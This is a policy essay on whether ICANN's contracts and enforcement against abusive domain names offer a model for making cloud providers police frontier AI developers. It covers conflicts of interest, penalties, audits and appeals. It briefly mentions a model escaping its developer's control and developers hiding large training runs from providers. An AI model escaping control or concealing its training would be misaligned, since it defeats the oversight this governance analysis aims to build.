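FUNNULL already spread its purchases across registrars. On 28 September 2024, it registered the numbered names from 00044.pink to 00099.pink through three of them. Rose and Aaron think it did this to avoid detection, but they didn't show that FUNNULL left any registrar because of ICANN's enforcement. Evidence of such displacement remains indirect. Abuse can also be very concentrated for a short time. The NetBeacon Institute recorded two record highs in March 2025 and traced a spike in phishing to two registrars. In Interisle's study, five registrars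 accounted for half of the listed names.

### Did the 2024 amendments make a difference?

Registrars probably act more often than they did soon after the amendments. The DNS Research Federation found that registries and registrars disabled 13% of reported phishing and malware names within 24 hours in September 2024, and 20% in early 2025. It considers the first day the most important because criminals do most of their damage then, before abandoning the name. Even in early 2025, four out of five reported names still worked after that day. The federation's figures start five months after the amendments took effect, so they don't show whether registrars were slower before.

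Abuse doesn't appear to have fallen overall. Interisle's *Cybercrime Events Surge 60% Globally as Criminals Exploit Easy Access to Internet* (2025) reported a 149% rise in malicious registrations over a year, and NetBeacon's record highs came 11 months after the amendments. Some of the rise in registrations could come from criminals replacing domain names more often, or from security companies getting better at detecting malicious names.

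No one yet knows whether the contract caused any of this. Abuse might have risen faster without the amendments, and registrars might have improved anyway under pressure from police, governments and large customers. The NetBeacon Institute launched its measurements nearly two years before the amendments took effect, so researchers could use its data to compare abuse before and after. But prices, blocklists and criminals' methods also changed over those years, so any difference might not be due to the amendments.

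Country-code domains could provide a comparison group, because ICANN's abuse terms don't apply to them. Domains under ICANN's contracts have 63% of all names but about 82% of those on blocklists, according to Rose and Aaron, so a name under ICANN's terms is about 2.7 times as likely to be on a list as a country-code name. Other differences could explain this gap, since some country-code domains cost more or accept only local residents. A better study would check whether the gap narrowed after April 2024, though many registrars sell both kinds of name and may have improved their handling of both.

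ICANN plans to look for problems without waiting for complaints. Under its *Proactive DNS Abuse Mitigation Enforcement Framework* (2026), it would use indicators of abuse to choose which companies to review, then measure whether reported names stayed online for less time over the next two quarters. Time online is closer to what the amendments are supposed to change than the number of complaints or new registrations. As of April 2026, ICANN had not yet set the baseline for the comparison.

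Other gaps remain. The GNSO's *DNS Abuse Small Team Report* (2025) reviewed the amendments and INFERMAL together, and ICANN's community is now considering a rule on associated names, which would require a registrar that finds one phishing name to check the same customer's other names. Such a check might have caught the rest of the Telegram group. GAC's *DNS Abuse Mitigation* (2026) lists other weaknesses that concern governments, including the lack of identity checks when a customer's behaviour looks suspicious after registration. The Business Constituency, which represents ICANN's business users, complained in its *BC Comment on The Preliminary Issue Report on a Policy Development Process* (2025) that even a narrow new policy would probably take two years or more to become enforceable.

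### AI developers can't be replaced for 75 cents

None of these studies discusses AI, so any lesson for cloud providers is an inference. ICANN's difficulty in reducing phishing is weak evidence that similar terms would fail against a frontier developer. A phisher who loses a domain name can buy another within minutes, while a frontier developer would need far longer to replace a large cluster. A frontier developer's staff, offices and investors are also easy to identify, and there are only a handful of such developers, compared with millions of malicious names.

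The comparison is closer for people who misuse finished models. Someone who wants help with fraud can open an account with a false name and a prepaid card, then open another when the developer closes it. If one developer checks identities carefully, they can move to another developer or download an open model. ICANN's experience suggests that closing accounts one at a time won't reduce total misuse much, and that developers should check for other accounts with the same payment details or behaviour.

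ICANN can start most of its investigations from outside complaints, because phishing victims report it and customers pay security companies to look for it. Frontier developers would be harder to monitor this way. A secret training run has no victims yet, so a cloud rule-setter that waited for complaints would probably learn of a breach only after the model had done some harm.

The small number of developers also makes results harder to judge. With 8.5 million names, a 10% fall in abuse would be obvious, but a fall from two serious AI incidents one year to one the next could easily be chance. A rule-setter would have to examine each case, for instance by recording how many hours the provider took to act on evidence after receiving it. It should start recording this before the new terms take effect.

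The wording of ICANN's terms applies to cloud contracts more directly than the results do. Much like ICANN's 2013 contracts, Amazon's and Google's acceptable-use policies ban harmful conduct without obliging the provider to act. A rule-setter that copied only the ban into cloud contracts would repeat a weakness that took ICANN almost 11 years to correct. The provider's own contract should specify what evidence obliges it to act and how soon.

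## When the gatekeeper profits from those it polices

A contract can specify when a cloud provider must act against an AI developer, but the provider may have strong commercial reasons to do nothing. Accountants and lawyers face a similar problem when the clients who pay them commit fraud. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should penalise such businesses for misconduct that they didn't commit but could have disrupted by withholding their cooperation. He thought that this approach needed four conditions:

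- The misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties on the wrongdoer don't deter it.
- Gatekeepers have too little private reason to stop it.
- Gatekeepers can and will stop it reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and wherever else the wrongdoer could go.
- The law can get gatekeepers to detect it at a reasonable cost.

Cloud providers can detect large training runs fairly cheaply and have some ability to stop them, but their willingness to do so is more doubtful. A bank that closes one suspicious account loses a tiny part of its business, but a cloud provider that cuts off a leading AI developer could lose one of its biggest customers and damage its own investment in that developer. The provider also has a reason to be too harsh, because cutting off the developer might remove a competitor to its own models.

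### What the largest providers have at stake

OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in revenue in the quarter to 30 September 2026. That was about 11% of Microsoft's total and more than it made from Xbox, according to Bishop (2026) in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*. Prior (2026), in *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*, reports $24.1 billion for the year to June, including Microsoft's share of OpenAI's own revenue. OpenAI also owed Microsoft $6 billion in unpaid bills at the end of that year. An analysis that Corden (2026) discusses in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* suggests that Microsoft's other AI business is much smaller.

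Microsoft is also a major shareholder in OpenAI. It held about 27% after OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, though later funding rounds may have diluted the stake.

Amazon and Google both own part of Anthropic. Anthropic's filing for its November 2026 public offering projected that Amazon would own 14.7% after the sale and Google 13.7%. *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (EconoTimes, 2026) explains that these shares generally carry no votes. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Amazon's stake is capped at 12%, which is hard to reconcile with the projection unless the cap counts shares differently. Rijo also reports that Google can make $30 billion of funding depend on Anthropic's revenue targets. Google therefore has some say over Anthropic's growth even without votes.

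Amazon had invested $18 billion in Anthropic by October 2026, and Google had an option worth $10 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). Cloud marketplaces, where providers sell other companies' products, supplied 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. Anthropic therefore depends on cloud companies for sales as well as chips.

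| | Microsoft and OpenAI | Amazon and Anthropic | Google and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments from the developer | $24.1 billion in the year to June 2026 | At least $110 billion promised through April 2036 | At least $121 billion promised |
| Provider's stake in the developer | About 27% in October 2025 | 14.7%, as projected before the share sale | 13.7%, as projected before the share sale |
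| Some of the provider's own models | Phi and MAI | Titan and Nova | Gemini |

These interests overlap because Microsoft also supplies Anthropic and Amazon also supplies OpenAI. In a scheme like ICANN's, Amazon would have to police Anthropic (which it partly owns), Anthropic's main rival OpenAI, and its own model developers.

### What competition authorities have found

*Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) is the most detailed public account of these relationships. In January 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, ordered the five companies to provide documents. Its staff published this report on their findings a year later. By then, the three providers had invested more than $20 billion in the two developers.

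The partnerships required developers to spend a large part of the cloud provider's investment on that provider's own cloud, which FTC staff called "circular spending". Providers also gave their partners discounts, some significantly larger than certain advertised discounts. In at least one partnership, the developer couldn't release a new model to its own customers before launching it on the provider's cloud.

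The cloud providers' influence over the AI developers' management varied. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until 2024, and at least one partnership gave the provider advance notice of important decisions. The staff did not judge whether any of this was illegal.

The FTC's staff did suggest how the partnerships might harm competition, and two of the agency's commissioners objected. Andrew Ferguson voted to publish the report but, in his *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), told readers to skip that part or read it "with tremendous skepticism". He argued that a quick study of three partnerships couldn't support broad conclusions. His criticism of the predictions is fair, but it doesn't affect what the staff found in the companies' documents. Ferguson became the FTC's chairman three days later. Seven months after that, the law firm Troutman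 still described the report's significance as uncertain in *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025).

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided in March 2025 that it couldn't review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger, because it believed that Microsoft had gained material influence over OpenAI in 2019 but didn't control it. That July, an inquiry group at the authority found that competition in cloud computing wasn't working well, partly because technical barriers and fees for moving data discouraged customers from switching providers. The group recommended that the authority consider giving Amazon and Microsoft "strategic market status", which would let it write conduct rules for each company.

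The European Commission followed in November 2025 by investigating whether Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds should come under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on powerful platforms.

These authorities mostly want customers to be able to leave a provider easily, but a provider can police a developer only if leaving is difficult or pointless. The two aims are compatible if every provider has to impose the same safety conditions, just as ICANN's registrars all have to impose the same terms on their customers.

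### The cost of losing a $2 billion customer

Consider a hypothetical developer that pays a cloud provider $2 billion a year, of which the provider keeps 30% as profit. The developer breaks a condition so seriously that the provider ought to cut it off. If a regulator would catch the provider one time in five for failing to do so, the sum is:

- profit lost by cutting off the developer: $2 billion × 0.30 = $600 million a year
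- penalty needed to deter the provider from doing nothing: $600 million ÷ 0.20 = $3 billion for each year of lost business

A $1 billion penalty would cost the provider only $200 million on average, so the provider would be better off keeping the customer and risking it. If the contract had five years left, the penalty would have to exceed $15 billion to change that, ignoring the lower value of later profits.

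For a customer as large as OpenAI, it is hard to imagine any law setting a large enough penalty. Microsoft doesn't disclose its profit margin on this business, as Prior points out, but at 30% it would have made about $7.2 billion on its revenue from OpenAI in the year to June. With the same one-in-five chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed $36 billion for each year of lost business. A fine of 3% of annual turnover, like those in the EU's AI Act, would cost Microsoft about $11 billion if its revenue continued at the latest quarterly rate. That would be enough only if the regulator caught about two in three failures.

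Better detection reduces the penalty a regulator needs. If the regulator caught half of all failures, the penalty for protecting the $2 billion customer would fall from $3 billion to $1.2 billion a year. This is a strong reason to spend money on monitoring, especially where courts would resist very large fines.

The calculation may overstate the provider's loss, because the provider would still have the chips. In one of the FTC's documents, a provider reasoned that if its AI partner ran out of money, it could resell the capacity it had built for the partner or use it internally. If the provider in the example could quickly rent out enough of the chips to replace 80% of the lost profit, cutting off the developer would cost it only $120 million a year, and the necessary penalty would fall to $600 million. Providers therefore lose less money by enforcing the rules during a chip shortage than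 when they have spare capacity.

Shareholdings have the opposite effect. If the developer were worth $1 trillion and the provider owned 14.7% of it, a 1% fall in the developer's value would cost the provider $1.47 billion, more than twice the annual profit from the rental in the example. The shares would also lose value if investors learned of the breach some other way, so a provider with a large stake has a reason to keep quiet about it as well as to avoid acting.

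The rental contract could reduce a provider's temptation to avoid suspending a developer by requiring the developer to keep paying during a suspension. Anthropic has already promised minimum payments whether or not it uses the capacity, but Sean notes that it pays only as providers deliver that capacity, so it might owe nothing for chips that a provider refused to supply. A clause covering suspensions would change this, but it should hold the payments in a separate account until someone independent has reviewed the case. Otherwise, the provider could use a doubtful suspension to collect rent from two customers for the same chips.

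### When the customer is also a rival

Large penalties for doing nothing can make a provider too quick to suspend customers, which is especially dangerous when the customer is also a competitor. A provider that wanted to delay a rival's next model could report a suspicious reading from the cluster and pause the training run for a month while it asked questions. Even if the suspicion proved false, the rival would release its model late. To discourage this, a rule-setter would need to penalize unjustified suspensions as well as failures to act.

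Reports that the safety conditions required from developers, such as advance notice of a large training run, would also give the cloud provider information that any competitor would want.

The FTC found that providers already learn a great deal from their AI partners. At least one could see how many customers its partner had and how they used the partner's API. One document described a partnership as a "crystal ball" for the computing equipment AI would need in later years. At least one partnership allowed employees to work inside the other company, which one respondent called the main way of passing on technical knowledge. Providers also sell access to many developers' models, and at least one made business decisions using data that compared the use of its own models with that of the others.

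Some providers saw these relationships partly as a way to catch up. One called its partnership a "bridge" until its own models became competitive, and another document included a warning that providers might "clone" their partners' research. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had the people, computing power, data and legal rights to continue the work itself. The companies have since changed their agreement, but the remark illustrates how a provider with rights to a partner's technology may lose less by cutting the partner off.

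Heim and colleagues acknowledge the competition concerns but expect their scheme to have only a limited effect on competition, because it would cover very few providers and customers. A narrow scheme would spare ordinary businesses, but the few customers it covers are the same companies that providers have invested in or compete with, so it is likely to include most of the conflicts of interest.

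A provider might treat its partner leniently and the partner's rivals harshly. FTC staff raised the possibility that a provider would limit other developers' access to computing power, but did not report that any provider had used safety as a pretext. *The New Gatekeepers* (Van Loo, 2020) describes how American regulators make firms write contracts that let those firms inspect other businesses and punish violations. Van Loo thinks this can help regulators with few resources, but warns of a more general risk, that a badly designed scheme gives private firms "an expansive area of unaccountable authority".

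### Why a provider might enforce the rules anyway

Cloud companies have their own reasons to stop dangerous customers. If a customer's cluster attacks other computers, the victims may block the provider's network addresses, which hurts everyone who shares them. A model that escaped its developer's control could damage the provider's own systems. In such cases, the provider would probably act quickly whatever the contract said.

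Providers also have a reputation to protect. The technology blog Interconnected argued in 2023 that the largest clouds were already good at compliance because they served banks, which are demanding and pay well. A provider could lose that business if it let sanctioned companies or criminals use the same data centres. *Microsoft CEO Nadella Touts AI Model Choice, Resilience* (Millward, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Nadella expected more AI users to choose suppliers that can prove they don't use a customer's knowledge for their own benefit. If he is right, a provider that exploited its compliance records would lose customers.

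Reputation matters more when the offending customer is small. At Microsoft's latest quarterly rate of revenue, a customer spending $2 billion a year would account for a little over half of one percent of annual sales. A scandal that drove away 1% of the other customers would cost more than losing that one. OpenAI's share was about 11%, so if Microsoft earned the same margin on all its business, a scandal would have to cost it about an eighth of its other sales to match the loss of OpenAI. Losses that large are possible after a disaster, but unlikely after a late report of a training run.

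A cloud provider's bank customers also can't punish it for ignoring an AI developer's breach if they never hear about it, and most of the conditions for AI developers concern events inside a data centre. Reputation therefore gives providers a good reason to stop visible attacks, but a weaker reason to question their best customers about incomplete paperwork.

Large providers may also welcome enforcement duties because they hold back smaller rivals. Interconnected expected such rules to strengthen the biggest clouds, since new companies would find compliance harder, and noted that Microsoft and OpenAI had promoted the idea. A provider could sincerely support know-your-customer rules because they keep out both criminals and competitors.

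### Abusive domain names bring in money too

Verisign, a for-profit company, earns the same fee for every .com name a registrar sells, even if the buyer plans to use it for phishing. Registrars also earn money from abusive customers, and the incentive to keep selling to them can be much stronger at companies that have many. At NiceNIC, 87.6% of the names registered in 2025 ended up on a blocklist, so turning away all those buyers would have eliminated most new sales.

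ICANN also has a financial interest. Most of its operating income comes from registries and registrars, and most of the fees they pay rise with the number of names. ICANN's 25-cent registry fee on each of the 8.5 million new names that reached a blocklist would have brought in about $2.1 million. This is a small part of a budget well over $100 million, so it seems unlikely to explain much of ICANN's caution. Still, a campaign that sharply reduced registrations would reduce ICANN's income.

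A registry collects its fee when someone registers a name, and it normally keeps the money unless the registrar deletes the name within five days. If the registry suspends the name a month later, it loses only a possible renewal, which a criminal was unlikely to buy anyway. Registries therefore have a stronger financial reason to avoid checking buyers before a sale than to avoid suspending names afterward. This may help explain why criminals could keep buying new names after ICANN's 2024 amendments.

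A cloud provider earns money from a developer for as long as it supplies the chips, so it would lose much more by cutting off the developer than Verisign loses by suspending a domain name. Providers would therefore probably be more reluctant to act than ICANN's experience suggests.

ICANN at least avoids a direct loss when it punishes a registrar, because the registrar's names usually move to other registrars, which continue to pay fees on them. A cloud rule-setter that charged providers for every chip-hour would lose income each time it stopped a large training run. It would do better to charge each provider a fixed annual fee based on the size of its data centres, or to get its budget from a government.

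### The decision to let registries own registrars

Domain names offer a closer precedent for a provider that competes with its customers. A registry that owns a registrar could give that registrar faster access to the registration system, or tell it which unregistered names people have been looking up. In the 1990s, Network Solutions gained considerable power by both running .com and selling .com names to the public. ICANN's later contracts generally limited a registry to a 15% stake in any registrar.

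The issue returned when ICANN prepared to add hundreds of new domains. Some applicants argued that a small registry needed its own registrar to find customers, while others feared that a registry would favour a registrar it owned. In March 2010 ICANN's board adopted strict separation as its starting position and invited the community to propose something better. A working group couldn't agree, and on 5 November the board decided to allow registries and registrars to own each other. It reasoned that ICANN's earlier contracts had been inconsistent, that companies might get around a ban, and that rules on conduct could deal with abuses.

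The US government kept a stricter rule for Verisign, the most powerful registry. When it revised its own agreement with the company in 2018, it relaxed the restrictions for Verisign's other domains but still barred it from acting as a registrar for .com. Conduct rules may be enough when a registry's customers have many alternatives, but a dominant registry may need to be banned from acting as a registrar.

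ICANN's agreement for .web sets conduct rules in Specification 9. Verisign may not give any registrar preferential access to its systems unless all registrars can qualify for it on similar terms. It may not use private information about people's searches to register the names they want before they do, a practice called front-running. If Verisign or a related company sells names as a registrar, that business must be a separate legal entity with separate accounts.

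A registry that also operates as a registrar must review its own compliance every year. Within 20 days of the year's end, it must send ICANN the results and a certificate from one of its executives, and ICANN may publish them. The registry must also tell ICANN promptly about any new ties to a registrar, and ICANN can pass the details to a competition authority. If ICANN audits a registry that has such ties, the registry pays for the part that examines its conduct.

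### Specification 9 in a cloud company

Equal access is easier to define for domain names than for chips. Verisign can let every registrar send requests to the same system, and serving one registrar hardly affects another. If a cloud provider has 20,000 new chips and two developers each want all of them, one will have to wait. Large customers also reserve capacity years ahead and help pay for the data centers. Requiring providers to offer chips to everyone on identical terms would be impractical, but a rule-setter could require them to publish how they prioritize customers during a shortage.

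Equal treatment in enforcement is more realistic. The provider would have to require the same evidence before suspending any developer, including its own model team, and give each the same time to reply. An inspector could then compare how long the provider took to question its own team, a partner and a rival after similar warnings. With so few large developers, the comparison would rest on a handful of cases, but an obvious double standard should still be visible.

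Separate legal entities and accounts would do less. If Google moved its cloud and its AI laboratory into different companies, Alphabet would still own both, collect the profits of both and have a stake in which model sold best. Separate accounts would at least show whether the laboratory paid a fair price for its chips and how much a partner was worth to the cloud business.

The more useful protection would be a strict limit on who can see compliance information. A small team could receive the training declarations and incident reports but be barred from passing them to anyone who designs models, sets prices or manages investments. This resembles the ban on front-running but would be harder to enforce. When a registry registers a name that someone has just searched for, the record shows the date and the owner. A provider that brought forward the launch of its own model after learning about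 a rival's training run could give many innocent explanations. Employees who move between the provider and its AI partners would make leaks even harder to trace.

The annual certificate costs little to produce, and an executive who signs a false one may face personal consequences. But the registry is reviewing its own behaviour. A certificate from a cloud provider with billions of dollars at stake would be more convincing if an outside auditor had checked the suspensions, the access logs and the cases in which the provider decided not to act.

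The specification would need to change before anyone copied it into a cloud contract. The agreement for .web mostly defines a company's ties to others by control, meaning the power to direct management or policies. Amazon's non-voting stake in Anthropic might not count as control, although the definition includes control through contracts and credit. A cloud version should cover any substantial shareholding, revenue share or loan, since a company can lose money on an investment without controlling it.

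Specification 9 also allows an exemption for a registry that keeps every name for itself and its affiliates, if the rules aren't needed to protect the public interest. That makes sense for a brand domain, which has no customers of outside registrars to protect. The same exemption in a cloud contract could excuse Google from the rules when it trains Gemini on its own chips. No customer would be treated unfairly, but Google would be checking only itself, so it would need more outside supervision than an ordinary provider.

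### Audits, liability, safe harbours and outside orders

Conduct rules leave the provider in charge of enforcement. A rule-setter could add an outside check, change what the provider has to pay, or take some decisions away from it.

| Remedy | Effect on leniency towards a valuable customer | Effect on harshness towards a rival | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audit | Raises the chance of detection | Can reveal unequal treatment | The auditor may want to keep the provider's business |
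| Legal liability | Makes the provider pay if the customer causes harm | May give the provider another reason to suspend | Usually works only after harm has occurred |
| Safe harbour | Protects a provider that acts from some lawsuits | May protect an unfair suspension | Doesn't replace the lost revenue |
| Independent body that orders cut-offs | Takes the decision away from the provider | Takes the decision away from the provider | Still needs the provider's evidence |

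An audit helps only if the auditor can report bad news without risking its income. In 2000 the American energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million, more than half of it for work other than the audit. Enron collapsed the following year, after Andersen had approved false accounts. To avoid a similar conflict, the rule-setter could choose the cloud provider's auditor and set its fee, even if the provider paid. It could also change auditors every few years and forbid them to sell the provider other services.

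Liability would make a provider pay for some of the harm it ignores. In *Foundations For Platform Liability*, Spier and Van Loo (2025) examine liability for technology platforms, which they see as central to harms that bad actors cause. In cloud computing, liability would suit a case where a provider kept a cluster running despite knowing that someone was using it to attack hospitals with stolen weights. It would be much less effective when a developer hid a training run that hurt nobody, because nobody could claim damages. A victim would also have to show that the provider's failure caused the harm. If a model caused a catastrophe, the damages might exceed what the provider could pay.

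A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it follows a specified procedure. For example, US law protects banks that report suspicious transactions. A cloud provider could get similar protection for reporting a customer in good faith or pausing a workload on agreed evidence, so that the customer couldn't win damages merely because the suspicion turned out to be wrong.

This protection should cover reports to the rule-setter, but it should cover a suspension only if the provider sends its evidence within a short deadline and treats its own team the same way. Under a broader safe harbour, a provider with competing models could disrupt a rival's work without being liable. American copyright law shields websites that promptly remove material after a valid complaint, which gives them a reason to remove it even when the claim is weak.

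For cut-off decisions, the strongest remedy would be an independent body, because it could give every provider the same order at once. In the earlier calculation, the provider profited from refusing to act partly because a competitor might take the $2 billion customer after a cut-off. If no participating provider could serve the developer, none would gain by being lenient. The provider could also truthfully tell an angry customer that the decision wasn't its own.

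The provider would still have an incentive to hide bad news about a partner, so such a body would have to receive some records automatically, such as chip-hours for each large customer, before anyone suspected a breach. It could then compare those records with the developer's declarations and ask the provider to explain any gap. A penalty for concealing evidence would be easier to apply than one for failing to suspend a developer, since an inspector would only have to show that the provider had the record and didn't send it.

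Except in emergencies, the provider could gather the facts and leave the decision to people who don't own shares in the developer or sell AI models.

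## Changing the rules and appealing decisions

AI developers change their models and methods much faster than most regulators change their rules, so the contract terms for cloud providers would need frequent updates. But an organization that could rewrite contracts quickly could also abuse that power. Companies bound by the contracts would want a say in new terms and a way to challenge decisions. ICANN has tried to give registries both, with mixed results.

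### Three ways to change a registry's contract

Verisign's agreement for .web requires it to follow consensus policies that didn't exist when it signed. The GNSO develops these policies in working groups that include registries, registrars, businesses and noncommercial users. Its council votes on the result, and ICANN's board decides whether to adopt it. If the board does, Verisign gets a reasonable period to comply. It can't refuse a policy that stays within the subjects Specification 1 permits.

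This route can take years and still fail. In September 2020 the GNSO's council approved a system through which police and others could request registrants' private details. In March 2026 the board chose not to adopt it and asked for more policy work, according to CADE's *ICANN approves governance updates and key operational decisions* (2026).

ICANN's board can change the rules faster in an emergency. By a two-thirds vote, it can immediately impose a temporary policy if the security or stability of the domain name system requires it. The board must renew the policy every 90 days, and it lapses after a year unless a consensus policy replaces it. The board used this power in May 2018, days before the EU's new privacy law took effect, to let registrars stop publishing most registrants' personal details. An interim policy then kept similar rules in place until the permanent one took effect in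 August 2025.

The second route, under section 7.6, is to amend all registries' agreements at once. ICANN's board must approve the amendment, and so must enough registries. Those voting yes must have paid at least two-thirds of all registries' fees in the previous year and must hold more than half of all registries' votes, with one vote for each top-level domain.

If the registries reject an amendment, ICANN's board may still be able to impose it. Two-thirds of the board must agree, after further consultation, that the change serves a compelling public interest and is no broader than necessary. A registry can challenge the amendment before three arbitrators, and the change doesn't bind that registry while the case continues. ICANN appears never to have imposed an amendment this way.

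ICANN can also negotiate a change with one registry alone.

| Route | Who must agree | What it can change | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus policy | The GNSO's council and ICANN's board | Only the permitted subjects | Usually years |
| Temporary policy | Two-thirds of the board | Urgent matters of security or stability | Immediate, for up to a year |
| Amendment to all agreements | The board and both majorities of registries | Most terms, but not the limits on consensus policies or the length of the agreement | About 17 months for the 2024 amendments |
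| Bilateral change | ICANN and one registry | Whatever the two agree on | As fast as they can agree |

### Seventeen months for the 2024 amendments

Registries and registrars themselves proposed the amendments that required them to act on DNS abuse. According to ICANN's *2024 Global Amendments to the 2013 Registrar Accreditation Agreement* (2024), their groups approached ICANN in November 2022. Formal talks began in January 2023, and the public could comment on a draft from late May to July. Voting ran from 9 October to 8 December. ICANN's board approved the amendments on 21 January 2024, and they took effect on 5 April.

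The votes, as ICANN's *Approved Resolutions* (2024) record them, were comfortably above the thresholds:

| Voters | Needed | Voted yes |
|---|---|---|
| Registries, by fees paid | $25.3 million | $30.5 million, or about 81% of all fees |
| Registries, by number of domains | 567 | 864, or about 76% |
| Registrars, by adjusted number of names managed | 90% | 94.01% |

Not voting counted as a no, so these majorities were harder to reach than they look. Murphy (2023), in *Registries and registrars vote ‘Yes’ to new DNS abuse rules*, inferred from the fee totals that the vote didn't include .com and .net, because Verisign runs them under separate agreements. ICANN would have to negotiate the same change with Verisign for these domains, the two largest it has under contract.

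The companies also had a lot of influence over the amendments they voted on. They proposed, and ICANN accepted, that the amendments would leave out website content and access to registration data, and wouldn't impose "pass-through requirements" on either group. A scheme that relies on passing conditions down a chain could therefore stall, because the companies that have to pass the conditions down can refuse to support any amendment that requires it.

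ICANN (2023) called the pace of this work "amazing". It was fast for ICANN but would be slow for AI. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in the same month that the registries and registrars made their proposal. By the time the amendments took effect, OpenAI had released GPT-4, Google had released two generations of Gemini, and Anthropic, which had no public model at the time of the proposal, had reached its third generation of Claude. Updates have since become even more frequent. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, observes that developers make small changes to their models' weights almost every week.

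Cloud providers can change their own public terms much faster than ICANN can. Amazon can change most terms of its standard agreement by posting a new version, though it promises 90 days' notice before weakening its service guarantees. Google generally gives 30 days' notice of material changes. The largest developers have negotiated contracts that probably can't change without their consent, so changing the public terms works mainly on smaller customers, who matter less for frontier AI.

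ICANN's voting rules would also work badly in such a concentrated market. If cloud providers voted in proportion to their market shares, any two of Amazon, Microsoft and Google would have more than a third of the vote and could block a change that needed two-thirds. Under the registrars' 90% rule, any one of the three could block a change. AI developers, like registrants, would have no vote under either rule.

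A more workable arrangement would put the lasting duties in the contract and the numerical thresholds in an annex. Changing a duty, such as reporting large training runs, would need wide consultation. The rule-setter could change the reporting threshold within weeks, but the new figure would expire after a year unless a fuller review approved it, much like ICANN's temporary policies. Ball suggests regulating the company that develops frontier models instead of each model, which would avoid some of the problem because the rules would still apply when the model changes.

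### The .name holders who were left out

A change negotiated only between ICANN and a registry operator can be quick because it leaves out the people it affects most. When .name opened in 2002, it offered names in the form jane.smith.name, with a matching e-mail address. In April 2026 Verisign, which runs .name, asked ICANN for permission to end these registrations and their e-mail forwarding. The request affected about 22,000 names, most of which were inactive, according to Verisign.

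ICANN approved the request in three weeks. Domain Brief's *Was eine Registrierung wert ist, wenn die Registry aufhört* explains that ICANN considered only security, stability and competition, and didn't look at what would happen to people who had paid in advance. In July, ICANN confirmed that Verisign could end existing registrations too. For the forwarding service, ICANN gave its permission in a letter issued "in lieu of a contract amendment" (Fessenden, 2026).

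Patrik Fältström, a former chair of ICANN's security committee, had held a name of this kind since 2001. In September he filed a request for reconsideration, which asks ICANN to look at a decision again. He objected only to Verisign cancelling names that people were using, not to it refusing new registrations. He also warned that if jane.smith.name disappeared, someone else could register smith.name, recreate Jane's old address and receive her mail, including password-reset messages.

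ICANN combined six such requests in October. On 5 November Verisign withdrew its plan and promised to support existing names as long as at least one registrar offered the service, according to Domain Brief's *Verisign will bestehende .name-Registrierungen auf der dritten Ebene doch weiter betreuen*. ICANN cancelled its July letters four days later, before ruling on any requests. CircleID's *Verisign Reverses Plan to Eliminate Existing .name Domains and Email Services* links the reversal to the registrants' objections.

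The registrants got most of what they wanted without a contract with ICANN, but they had to object after the decision. A cloud rule-setter could instead ask affected developers for their objections to a proposed change before approving it.

### The ten-year fight over .web

ICANN's independent review process is a stronger form of appeal. A panel of outside arbitrators, normally three, decides whether ICANN has broken its articles or bylaws. A person or company can bring a case without having a contract with ICANN, but must show that ICANN's conduct has materially affected them. Afilias, a company that has used the process, describes the panel's decisions as final and binding on ICANN. But the panel cannot replace the board's reasonable business judgment with its own.

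The dispute over .web shows how this works. Seven companies applied for the domain in 2012, including Afilias and a small company called Nu Dot Co. Verisign didn't apply, but in August 2015 it signed an agreement with Nu Dot Co that would let it take over .web if Nu Dot Co won. Afilias, later renamed Altanovo, described this agreement in its second request for review (Altanovo, 2023).

Nu Dot Co won ICANN's July 2016 auction with Verisign's money, paying $135 million, the amount of Afilias's losing bid. The other applicants had both legal and financial reasons to be angry. In a private auction they would have shared the winning payment, and one of them had promised Nu Dot Co at least $17 million if it lost, according to Domain Name Wire (2026). One rival sued ICANN, but a judge dismissed the case.

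Afilias began an independent review in November 2018. In May 2021 the panel found that ICANN had broken its bylaws by moving towards a contract with Nu Dot Co without deciding whether that company's deal with Verisign had violated ICANN's rules. Afilias had asked the panel to disqualify Nu Dot Co and award .web to Afilias. The panel refused and left that decision to ICANN's board.

Afilias won the ruling on ICANN's conduct but didn't get the domain. Domain Name Wire says that Afilias lost, while Afilias announced that it had prevailed.

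The board took almost two years to decide, and on 30 April 2023 it found for Nu Dot Co. Altanovo started a second review that July and withdrew it three years later. The parties had settled on confidential terms, according to CircleID's *The Long Wait for .web Ends* (2026). Murphy (2026) infers in *web could be a huge payday for Verisign* that Verisign paid Altanovo to drop the case, but neither company has confirmed this. Verisign signed the registry agreement on 22 July 2026, 10 years after the auction and 14 years after the applications.

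Verisign could wait for .web because it already earned money from .com and .net. An AI developer that lost its main cluster for even a few months could fall behind its competitors permanently. An appeal like this one would be almost useless to the developer unless someone could restore its access in the meantime.

### Can the winner of a review expect a remedy?

In early 2026, Sophia Bekele cited the weakness of ICANN's appeals in a reply to Charles Mok, who had written that ICANN couldn't be a model for governing AI. Bekele, whose company DotConnectAfrica had once applied to run .africa, argued in CircleID's *The IRP Docket Speaks Louder Than Theory* that Mok had overlooked the record of independent reviews, in which several companies had won their cases and gained almost nothing.

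In her own case, for example, a panel ruled in 2015 that ICANN's board had broken its bylaws in handling DotConnectAfrica's application, but another applicant got .africa. DotConnectAfrica then sued, but a court held that the company could not bring the same dispute there because its lawyers had told the review panel that it had no other forum. Another company, Dot Registry, won its review and an order for $235,000 in costs, but Bekele says that ICANN still denied its applications for .inc, .llc and .llp. The case over .persiangulf lasted 11 years and ended in January 2026, when it emerged that the company bringing it had legally ceased to exist in 2018.

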